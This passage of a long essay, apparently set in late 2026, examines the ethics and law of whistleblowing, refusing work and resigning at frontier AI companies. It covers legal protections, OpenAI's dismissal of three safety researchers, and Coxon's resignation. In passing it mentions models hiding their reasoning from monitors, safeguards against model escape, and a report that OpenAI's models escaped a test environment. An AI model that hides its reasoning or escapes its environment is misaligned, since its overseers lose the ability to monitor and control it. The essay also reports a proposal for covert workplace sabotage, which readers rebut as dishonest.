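An employee who meets conditions 1 to 3 may go public, because the danger is grave and the company has had a chance to deal with it. She has a duty to go public only if she also meets conditions 4 and 5. De George did not think she could be morally required to make a large sacrifice for a charge she couldn't support or a warning that would change nothing.

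Michael Davis objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this account fits few real whistleblowers. It treats them as rescuers, who must prevent a serious harm if they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice, but most of them suffer heavily and few prevent anything. Many also expose deception or fraud that does no physical harm. Davis tested the account on Roger Boisjoly, who testified about the Challenger disaster. The seven astronauts were already dead, and Boisjoly had little reason to expect that his testimony would save anyone else, but it seems plain that he was right to give it.

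Davis based the duty on complicity instead. On his theory, an employee who joined an organisation voluntarily must reveal what she learned through her work there if she believes that the organisation is committing a serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. Boisjoly had to testify because his company was giving investigators a misleading picture, and his silence would have made his own work part of it.

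The tester's case is difficult for both accounts because the danger is serious and possibly lawful, and she can't prove it in advance. De George wrote of harm that a product *will* do. A strict reading would rule out almost any warning about an AI catastrophe until it was too late, so it makes more sense to read him as including grave risks, in which case she may go public.

Whether she has a duty depends partly on what she has to prove. She can document how little the company knew about the model when it released it, though not that the model will help anybody build a weapon. Suppose specialists put the chance of a dangerous flaw at 10% before testing (an invented figure). By her earlier estimate, automated attempts would find such a flaw 39% of the time in one week and 86% of the time in four. A clean result would therefore leave about a 6.3% chance of a flaw after one week and about 1.5%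 after four. An impartial observer could conclude from her test logs that the company had accepted roughly four times the risk it needed to, without believing that a catastrophe was likely.

She is more likely to have a duty to speak under Davis's theory, since she doesn't have to show that speaking will work. But she has to be right that the company is doing something seriously wrong, and reasonable people disagree about how much risk a company may take. Her case is stronger if it rests on the published summary, because her own results are in it and it is easier to show that a summary misleads people than that a risk is too high.

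Davis's theory also leaves out what a person would lose by speaking, so someone who would lose her visa has as much duty to speak as someone with a fortune in shares. Under the theory, a recruiter who happens to see the test schedule on a colleague's screen has no duty, though it would be odd if she could simply ignore what she saw. De George's conditions fit her case better, because they apply to anyone who learns of the danger.

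### Four audiences

Whether disclosure will do any good depends on whom the tester tells.

A regulator, such as a state attorney general, may be able to demand documents and question executives, and the law protects reports to officials more often than reports to anyone else. Officials can usually receive company secrets in confidence. A federal trade-secrets law gives immunity to someone who shares secrets this way to report a suspected violation of law, but an employee who suspects no violation can't safely rely on it. The risk of spreading dangerous information is fairly low, although government systems do get hacked. A bigger problem is that officials may have no power to act on a risk that breaks no law, or no staff who understand it.

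An outside safety organisation such as METR can tell an employee whether her fear is reasonable. Sharing company secrets with it will normally break her contract unless the company has authorised the conversation. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR's embedded team, except for some categories such as model designs, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times. thezvi notes that Apollo Research can't publish anything based on its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Specialists are used to handling dangerous material, but each organisation that holds it is another place somebody could steal it from.

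A journalist can bring a concern to people whom the company would rather not hear from. In late September 2026 the New York Times revealed that staff had warned OpenAI's executives about poor supervision of its model tests, and that the executives had put the release schedule first (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A month later, twenty House Democrats pointed out that OpenAI had left those warnings out of its August reply to an earlier congressional letter (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They could not have noticed the omission without the newspaper's report. But whistleblower laws in the United States rarely protect an employee who talks to the press, and a reporter may publish more than the employee expected.

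An employee who appeals directly to the public can choose her own words and reach everyone at once. But nothing she discloses stays confidential, so criminals and rival companies can read it too. A public appeal works best for opinions and for facts that are already public.

When an employee knows that a model's safeguards can be defeated, the dangerous information is usually a small part of what they know. Computer-security researchers often tell a company privately about a flaw and give it a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix it before they publish. An employee could likewise tell an official that a filter fails without revealing the wording that defeats it, and describe the method only to someone equipped to check it. Withholding the method works less well if the company has released the model's weights, because it can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

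Companies can call information dangerous when it is only embarrassing. An employee can ask whether a particular sentence would let a criminal or a competitor do anything new. Knowing that testing took one week would help neither of them, but details of a model's design might. On 1 September 2026, The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused but worried publicly about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. A leak meant as a warning could contribute to such a race by showing competitors what to copy.

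### What the law protected in December 2026

The table sets out the main protections. It leaves out exceptions and deadlines, and an employee should check both with a lawyer.

| Law | Who has protection | What she must believe, with good reason | Whom she can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or it has broken the frontier AI law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
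| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | The company has broken a law or regulation | A government agency, or someone inside the company with authority over her or over the problem |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and some contractors | The company has broken a law, or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
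| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | The company has broken a law, or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety | A supervisor, senior officer or director, or a public body |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants | The company has breached the AI Act or other listed EU law | The company, a public authority and, in limited cases, the public |
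| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies | The company has committed securities fraud or certain other frauds, or has broken a securities rule | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress |

SB 53 fits the tester best. It defines catastrophic risk using the thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage that Anthropic borrowed for its draft bill. One of the causes it lists is a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, so it covers the kind of danger she fears. It is less certain whether one unfinished test shows that the danger is "specific and substantial", because the law took effect only in January 2026 and courts have had little time to interpret it.

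She can contact the attorney general without first exhausting the company's internal channels. If the company dismisses her, she must show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the summary that leaves out her unfinished tests may be illegal. An employee shouldn't decide by herself that she has no violation to report.

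New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general law, which, like the Illinois act, covers dangers that break no rule. Someone at a New York office therefore has protection that a recruiter in San Francisco lacks. The state frontier laws may not last in their present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would federalise those of California, New York and Illinois. Politico reported that a revised version would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

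The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A worker can report a breach to an authority without telling her employer. She can go public if the authority doesn't take appropriate action by its deadline, normally three months, or if she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent danger. The directive covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, so badly neglecting a grave danger may count as a breach. An engineer in California can send information to the EU's AI Office, though she probably couldn't use European law to get her job back. For staff at Google DeepMind in London, British law protects some disclosures about danger to a person's health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

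Securities law protects people who report that a company has misled investors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley may cover employees of listed companies with AI products, a group that has included Anthropic since November. OpenAI's staff can't rely on it in the same way while their company is private. But a Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars anyone, including a private company, from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the Commission. People who report to it in writing can also gain protection from retaliation. These protections help the tester only if the company has told investors something false or misleading about its safeguards, because taking a reckless risk isn't fraud if the company has described it honestly to them.

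The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. In the text published by the U.S. Congress, an "AI violation" includes failing to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no other law. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers this the bill's most important feature. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, a worker who suffered retaliation could seek her job back, twice her lost wages, and damages, and she could not waive those rights in an employment contract. The bill also covers former employees and independent contractors, but AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wants it to protect more people.

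Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Until then, a worried employee with no legal violation to report has little to rely on outside a few situations. The tester can report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general. A colleague in New York or Illinois can report a substantial and specific danger to a public body. A recruiter in California has to rely mainly on the company's own promises not to retaliate, which the company can reinterpret. None of these American laws reliably protects any of them for telling a journalist about a danger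 that breaks no law.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the company's technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing" and helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

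The dispute grew out of their work on monitoring. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of deception. During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide more of the reasoning. Balesni circulated it at OpenAI and helped write a similar one. Balesni said he had permission to discuss the subject with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the version he gave him. Meanwhile, METR hired Greenblatt to help examine the Hugging Face logs, and Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

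After The Information published its article about Astra, OpenAI began a leak investigation. According to Hindustan Times, security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

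OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. The company told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement by OpenAI's research leaders, who wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' published letter. They insisted that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was only one reason for the dismissals.

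The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, add that they had no reason to leak the Astra story, because it undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, with nothing in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

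Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she said it failed to remove the access when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. The OpenAI spokeswoman said that the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They described the three as "apparent whistleblowers". That description doesn't quite match the account of the researchers, who say they disclosed no secrets and were doing work the company had approved.

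The two sides agree that some of the researchers used Signal, that they had argued openly about safety, and that OpenAI dismissed them after a leak investigation. They disagree about whether anyone passed on protected information, whether the three knew the rules, and why the company acted. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect its employees' privacy or because its case is weak. It had tolerated blunt criticism before. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, and very happy to be allowed to say so. That makes it less likely that the company simply punished the three for speaking out, but it doesn't explain why it gave no written reasons. Even Balesni wrote that part of him hoped it was only a bad investigation by paranoid, sleepless people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires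 three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

SB 53 might only partly help the three. It doesn't protect disclosures to METR or Redwood Research, but it could protect warnings the three gave inside OpenAI about a catastrophic risk, if those warnings contributed to the dismissals.

Whoever is right, the episode has made outside contact more frightening. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He and his two colleagues asked OpenAI to publish clear rules for working with outside organisations, and the company agreed with their recommendations. Until it has such rules, an employee who deals with evaluators should get written permission that names the people she may talk to, the subjects she may discuss and the apps she may use. Korbak pointed out that disappearing messages protect a conversation from thieves, but they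 also destroy the record that might show she did nothing wrong.

### Speaking publicly and keeping the job

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks took a less risky course in September 2026, when they published their fears about AI and kept their jobs at Anthropic. Both shared opinions, not company secrets, though Hubinger came close to disclosing an internal fact when he wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

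Such statements are valuable because they go against the speaker's apparent interests. An outsider who warns of extinction may not know what the companies are doing, whereas Hubinger leads the team that would have to write the missing plan. His statement also makes it harder for Anthropic to tell lawmakers that it has the problem under control. A serving employee can later answer questions and correct exaggerations, which an anonymous source can't easily do.

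Employees who say publicly that they fear AI may kill everyone give the public little it can check. A company can tolerate such an employee more easily than one who reveals that it skipped a particular test. It may even benefit, since customers and recruits may conclude that a company with such frank staff must be careful. Employees can reduce this problem by also saying what evidence would change their estimate of the risk and what they want their employer to do.

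One employee keeping their job after speaking out doesn't prove that others can speak safely. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Balesni had posted that he worked there and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, which is close to Hubinger's estimate. OpenAI denies that his views played any part in his dismissal, but a colleague considering a similar post can't be sure. American private employers can generally dismiss people for lawful speech they dislike. But California limits employers' control over their employees' political activities, which may help someone who publicly supports an AI bill, and labour law protects some statements about working conditions.

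Two years earlier, in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had sought firmer promises in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

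The signers asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other methods had failed. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit agreements shortly before the letter, and SB 53 later required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Neither change gives staff the right to publish confidential warnings when other methods fail.

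### Whether to go inside first

There are good reasons for De George's condition that an employee exhaust internal channels first. Her manager may know something that answers her concern, and the company may fix the problem faster than a regulator could. Resolving the concern internally also spares innocent colleagues a public scandal. But by raising it internally, she identifies herself to the company as the person who is worried.

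Suppose 30 people knew that the testing had shrunk to one week, and only the tester and one colleague objected in writing. If an article about the schedule appears, investigators will probably question those two first, even if one of the other 28 talked to the reporter. The three OpenAI researchers had argued against opaque designs for months before the company questioned them about an article on that subject. The company may have suspected them more for their links to Greenblatt than for their arguments, but other staff will have noticed both.

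An earlier OpenAI case also worries people who are considering going to the board. The company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes the company really fired him for warning the board about security.

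Staying anonymous, however, can make retaliation harder to prove. An employee normally has to show that the company knew or suspected she had reported something, and an email sent under her own name helps to prove that. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation. It would be harder still for someone who had left no record of her objection.

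The duty to raise a concern internally first should therefore depend on what doing so would achieve. If a colleague has already put the same facts to the board and the board has refused to act, the tester learns nothing by repeating them under her own name. If managers would probably destroy the evidence, or people could be hurt within days, she can reasonably go straight to an official. Similarly, under New York's law, an employee is normally expected to make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before going to a public body, unless she reasonably fears an imminent and serious danger or the destruction of evidence. When the danger is less urgent and nobody has raised it, the tester should normally give the company a chance to answer, using its anonymous channel if she distrusts her managers.

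That channel may not conceal her identity for long if only two people could have written the report. She can leave out details that point to her, such as the exact time of a meeting, as long as the report still contains enough to investigate. She should assume that the company can see what she prints, copies or searches for on its systems.

### Independent legal advice

The best time for an employee to see a lawyer is before she sends the first message that could identify her. A lawyer can tell her whether a danger she thinks is lawful actually breaks a rule, which official can act on it, and which documents she may keep. Her conversations with a lawyer she consults on her own behalf are normally confidential, but the company's lawyers represent the company, even when they are kind to her.

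An employee taking a concern outside the company should call from her own phone and begin with a general description that leaves out technical secrets. She shouldn't download files beforehand in case they prove useful. Courts tend to be less sympathetic to someone who copied thousands of documents than to someone who kept the few that show the problem, and the company may be able to fire her for the copying alone. Dated notes of who decided what are safer, provided they contain no confidential technical details.

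Several nonprofits help people in her position. Whistleblower Aid provides free legal help in the United States, and the Government Accountability Project has long represented employees who report dangers to the public. Psst.org stores people's information in an encrypted digital safe and can connect people who deposit similar concerns. That may let the tester find the colleague who shares her worry without either of them having to raise it first. AIWI's Third Opinion service helps AI staff put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential details, which is useful to someone who isn't yet sure there is anything to report. In Britain, the charity Protect runs a free and confidential advice line.

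These groups have too few staff to take every case. An employee with valuable shares can usually afford a few hours with a private employment lawyer, and should ask whether the lawyer's firm also works for her employer.

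## Deciding whether to stay, refuse some work or leave

The model-training engineer asked the head of her division to hold the reckless release until the filters passed an agreed test, and he refused. She and two colleagues then took the request to the safety committee, which also refused. The release is now two months away. She can stay and keep pressing, stay but decline to work on this release, or resign.

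### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic study of this choice. When an organisation gets worse, its customers and members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to improve it, which he called voice. The possibility of exit gives complaints much of their force, because a manager has more reason to listen to an engineer who might join a rival, but once she has left she can't speak up in meetings.

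Hirschman's thinking began with the question of why the Nigerian railways gave bad service even though lorries competed with them for freight. He concluded that the competition had made improvement less likely. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain, and they could survive on public money without those customers.

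An AI company could lose its critics in the same way. Suppose 20 of its 100 researchers think its releases are reckless. If the ten most worried resign and the company replaces them with people who aren't worried, only 10% of its researchers will still hold that view. Those ten will also have lost the colleagues most likely to draft a letter or call a director.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), seven people left in 2021 to start Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. Several senior safety staff left in spring 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved their team. But 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's first safety policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, so the people who left in 2021 may have changed OpenAI from outside.

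In Hirschman's account, loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives them time to complain. It helps only if managers believe loyal staff might eventually leave. An engineer who tells everyone she would never quit gives up much of her bargaining power.

Hirschman also distinguished leaving a bad shop, which frees the customer from its service, from leaving an organisation that endangers everyone. The engineer would still be exposed to an AI catastrophe after changing jobs. He thought that for people in her position, leaving means resigning in protest and fighting the organisation from outside. He also saw that as such an organisation gets more dangerous, its worried members become more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst. That conviction could keep the engineer in her job however badly the company behaved.

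### The case for staying

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes a company in a great hurry whose leaders talk about AI risk but do little about it. Ten of its employees seriously worry that its models might act against the people who control them. Shlegeris thinks these ten could substantially reduce the danger. They could collect evidence that models misbehave, add safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape, and do research towards models that people can reasonably trust. Since they would have little authority, their safeguards would have to use few resources and cause almost no trouble for other teams. He sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power.

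If one of the ten leaves, the company loses a tenth of this effort. Shlegeris therefore usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where one more person makes less difference because so many others would try to add reasonable safeguards. His argument oddly implies that a safety researcher may have the most reason to stay at the least responsible company, provided it lets her work.

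Some people who discussed the essay thought he was too hopeful. One, drawing on experience at Google, replied that almost every useful safeguard disturbs someone else's work, and that ten typical safety researchers might get 0.3% of the computing power. Others pointed out that the company could stop hiring worried people, or give its riskiest project to a small trusted group and tell nobody else about it. The case for staying is much weaker if the ten can't find out what they are supposed to make safe.

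In a guide it substantially revised in August 2024, 80,000 Hours supports staying in only some jobs at AI companies. It recommends roles in safety research, security and safety policy, partly because insiders can study stronger models than outsiders can. It advises against most other jobs, including sales and operations, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders. It also says hoping to influence the company's culture shouldn't be a main reason for taking a job there.

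By that advice, the engineer probably shouldn't have taken her job, since 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models does the most to speed up dangerous AI. But in three years there she has earned credibility that a new recruit would lack. That is a reason to use it soon, though a poor reason to keep training models for another three years.

### The case for leaving

Other writers think that worried people should not join these companies. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that as long as nobody has a reliable way to align AI, we should strongly presume that helping to advance it is one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. It also argues that doing only safety research doesn't solve the problem, because most of the companies' safety work either helps them build larger models or gives them an excuse to build them, and doesn't address the hardest problems.

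*Do you work at an AI lab?* advises current lab staff to quit today and supplies a short resignation email. Thoreau likewise advised the tax-gatherer to resign. One reader objected that a replacement would probably be almost as good at making models more powerful and would care far less about the danger. The reader wanted worried staff to stay until there were enough of them to press their bosses for a pause. The post's author replied that the time for a pause had already come.

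A respected researcher who stays lends the company her good name, which is one reason to leave. She may also overestimate her influence on her colleagues and underestimate their influence on her. And outsiders can easily verify that she has resigned, but they have to take her word that she is pressing for reform in private.

People who disagree about whether to stay often disagree about what would make the world safer. According to a comment on *Safety researchers should take public stance*, someone who thinks a ban on superhuman AI is the most important goal has little reason to work for a company building it. Others who expect more from gradual improvements may think it foolish to give up influence inside the company for a public gesture.

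They also disagree about whether today's safeguards will still work on much more capable models. If they will, a safety team that improves them each year is making progress, but if not, it may be helping the company reach the dangerous models sooner. Both sides may care equally about safety, so an engineer can't settle this by asking which side cares more.

### An estimate in invented units

Suppose the engineer's work adds 10 units of harm, and a replacement would do 90% as much. If she leaves, the replacement adds 9 units, so staying adds only 1. Suppose she also has a 2% chance of winning a reform worth 100 units of good if she stays, and no chance if she leaves. That chance is worth 2 units on average, so staying is better than leaving by 1 unit.

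If a replacement would do only 60% as much harm, staying adds 4 units of harm instead of 1, for a net loss of 2. A public departure worth 1.5 units, perhaps because it prompts lawmakers to act, would be better than staying in both cases. The table also includes open refusal, assuming that refusing this work would halve her chance of winning the reform to 1%.

| What she does | If a replacement would do 90% of the harm | If a replacement would do 60% |
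|---|---|---|
| Stays and does the work | +1 | −2 |
| Stays but refuses this work | +1 | +1 |
| Leaves quietly | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves in public | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Refusal works well in the second case because the company gives the work she refuses to someone less effective, while she keeps some influence. The calculation changes for a safety tester. If her tests prevent 10 units of harm and a replacement's would prevent 6, staying prevents 4 more units, not counting any chance of reform.

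Nobody can measure how much harm the engineer's work does, how likely she is to win the reform, how much good the reform would do, or how valuable a public departure would be. She can learn a little about how easily the company could replace her by asking how long it took to fill the last similar vacancy, but 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model for it to be an important factor.

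The unknown inputs can easily reverse the answer. In the first case, doing the work scores 0.5 units lower than leaving quietly if her chance of winning the reform is 0.5%, but 4 units higher if the chance is 5%. She has no good evidence for choosing between those figures, and if she wants to stay, she will find it easy to believe the 5%. A friend who has no shares in the company could help by estimating the chances before either of them does the arithmetic.

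She can use the estimate to see which guess her decision depends on. If she is staying only because of the reform, she should be able to name the reform and the person who could approve it. She may also think, as Williams did about George the chemist, that she should refuse some work even if the estimate favours doing it.

### Refusing openly

In September 2026, around the time Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, one critic of the AI companies proposed that worried staff use conscientious refusal more often. The critic argued that they should openly stop doing harmful work and make their employers decide whether to fire them. If the whole company was behaving badly, the critic said, staff should refuse all work until it changed, for example by halting its training runs.

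The argument was that dismissing an employee who refused some work would hurt the company. Her colleagues would see her punished for following her conscience, and journalists would have a better story than an ordinary resignation. Managers might therefore negotiate. By staying, she might also keep her job from going to someone with fewer scruples.

Sceptics replied that the company would probably sideline her rather than negotiate or fire her. It could give her unimportant work, stop inviting her to meetings, and wait for a mistake that would justify dismissing her. By then, few people outside the company would remember why she had refused. If she resigned instead, she could choose the day and explain her reasons before the company gave its version.

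OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn gives both sides some support. The researchers hadn't refused any work, but they had openly criticised the company. The dismissals made international news and frightened colleagues, which harmed the company somewhat. But that didn't stop OpenAI, and its reasons remain in dispute.

Open refusal can work for some people. One OpenAI researcher says they decided before joining not to work on anything harmful, including making models more capable, and have since turned down many opportunities. The researcher admits to unusual advantages, including a relaxed first manager and an established reputation in machine learning.

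Refusal works best when the task is easy to identify. The engineer could tell her manager in writing that she won't work on the final training run for this release, explain why, and say that she will return to it once the filters pass the test. She could offer to build the filters in the meantime. She should give him enough notice to hand over the run safely, because an abandoned run could be dangerous too.

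Refusing some work is harder for someone whose whole job is mildly objectionable. A safety researcher who thinks her team's work mainly helps to sell the product has no single task to decline, and if she refuses everything, the company can truthfully say it dismissed her for not working. California and New York protect employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, but a reckless release may be legal.

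### Secretly working badly

*OpenAI employees*, a post from early 2026, instead tells OpenAI's staff that they needn't quit but should stop doing good work. It appeared after OpenAI had agreed to military work that, according to the post, Anthropic had refused on ethical grounds. The post recommends that staff overlook bugs, pretend to review AI-written code, and ignore an unplugged cable or a water leak. It also suggests that they could blame a colleague who has recently left if something goes wrong.

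Several readers objected that this is dishonest. An employee who secretly works badly takes her pay and lets her colleagues rely on her while she tries to make their project fail. She could honestly resign instead, and probably find another well-paid job. Her deception would also make her less believable if she later reported a danger, and managers who suspected sabotage would have a good excuse to watch every critic more closely.

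Defenders replied that employees agree to do certain work, not to serve every ambition of the chief executive. They also argued that OpenAI had broken its side of the bargain first by moving away from the charitable mission that attracted some of its staff. That might release an employee from her loyalty to the company, but it doesn't entitle her to deceive a colleague who depends on her code review.

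Some readers compared the proposal to working to rule, in which employees do only what their contracts require. Unions usually announce this beforehand, so managers can respond. The tactic is slow, and American labour law may not protect it, but it doesn't require anyone to lie.

The safety objection is even stronger. The bug an engineer ignores might be in the software that keeps a model from reaching the internet, and OpenAI's models had already escaped from one test environment by July. Poor work on alignment could produce a model that is just as powerful but harder to control. An employee can't be sure that her carelessness will slow the company down without making its models more dangerous. If she wants to stop helping, she should say so, so that someone careful can take over the work.

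### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pre-training, which 80,000 Hours considers the work most likely to speed up dangerous AI. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and had found its efforts sincere. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperformed people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together.

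On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In his view, many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to build such AI first because no rival would act as responsibly.

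According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. He didn't claim that the work was fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. But he expected that it would eventually have to, because companies under pressure to race cut corners, and he thought its fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive. So he was resigning over a prediction and a principle, which an outsider can't check as they could check whether a company had skipped a test.

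He was more hopeful about agreements. In his post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, he wrote that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He thought avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked other researchers to imagine starting a training run for a superintelligent model without properly understanding how it thinks. He asked whether they should stay quiet or use the moment to demand different conditions, but he didn't tell them all to resign.

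Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, which would have been shortly before the company listed on 19 November. Giving up the shares made it harder to accuse him of promoting his employer, though he still had shares in OpenAI from his earlier job.

Axios reported that Coxon's post received more than 115 million views within about a day. Two senior colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of it. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, replied that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing towards self-improving AI, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Coxon had probably prepared for the attention, since newspapers can rarely arrange and publish an interview on the day of a surprise resignation.

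On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council. News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reports that he called the companies extremely reckless. He told the council that nobody knew how to stop models from developing goals of their own, and that a start-up's habits might suit a photo-sharing app but not the most powerful technology ever built.

At Stanford University on 9 November, he called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but hesitated to give them up, explaining that he liked money. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that after people mocked him online, he promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, but he had not named any by 19 November. His hesitation doesn't weaken his argument about the race, but it does show that someone can give up one company's shares on principle and still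 find it hard to part with another's.

On the day Anthropic listed, Coxon spoke to protesters outside its headquarters. He wanted the company to refuse to let AI systems build their successors. He had first announced that he was leaving the industry, and now planned to work for a nonprofit. He told AFP that he would have liked to do safety research but thought there wasn't enough time, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He thought only political action would slow the companies down.

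It is hard to tell how much his resignation changed. Within four days, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff had announced itself and Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace. But the companies' security incidents had already made both steps more likely, and an essay or a staff group may take weeks to prepare. Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. Anthropic still went ahead with the largest stock-market listing in history.

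The best evidence that Coxon achieved something is what Hubinger and Marks wrote in response to him. He prompted current staff to say on the record what the public had mostly heard from critics. He acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race on its own, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. People who leave later may also get less attention, because journalists have already covered this story.

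### Other departures

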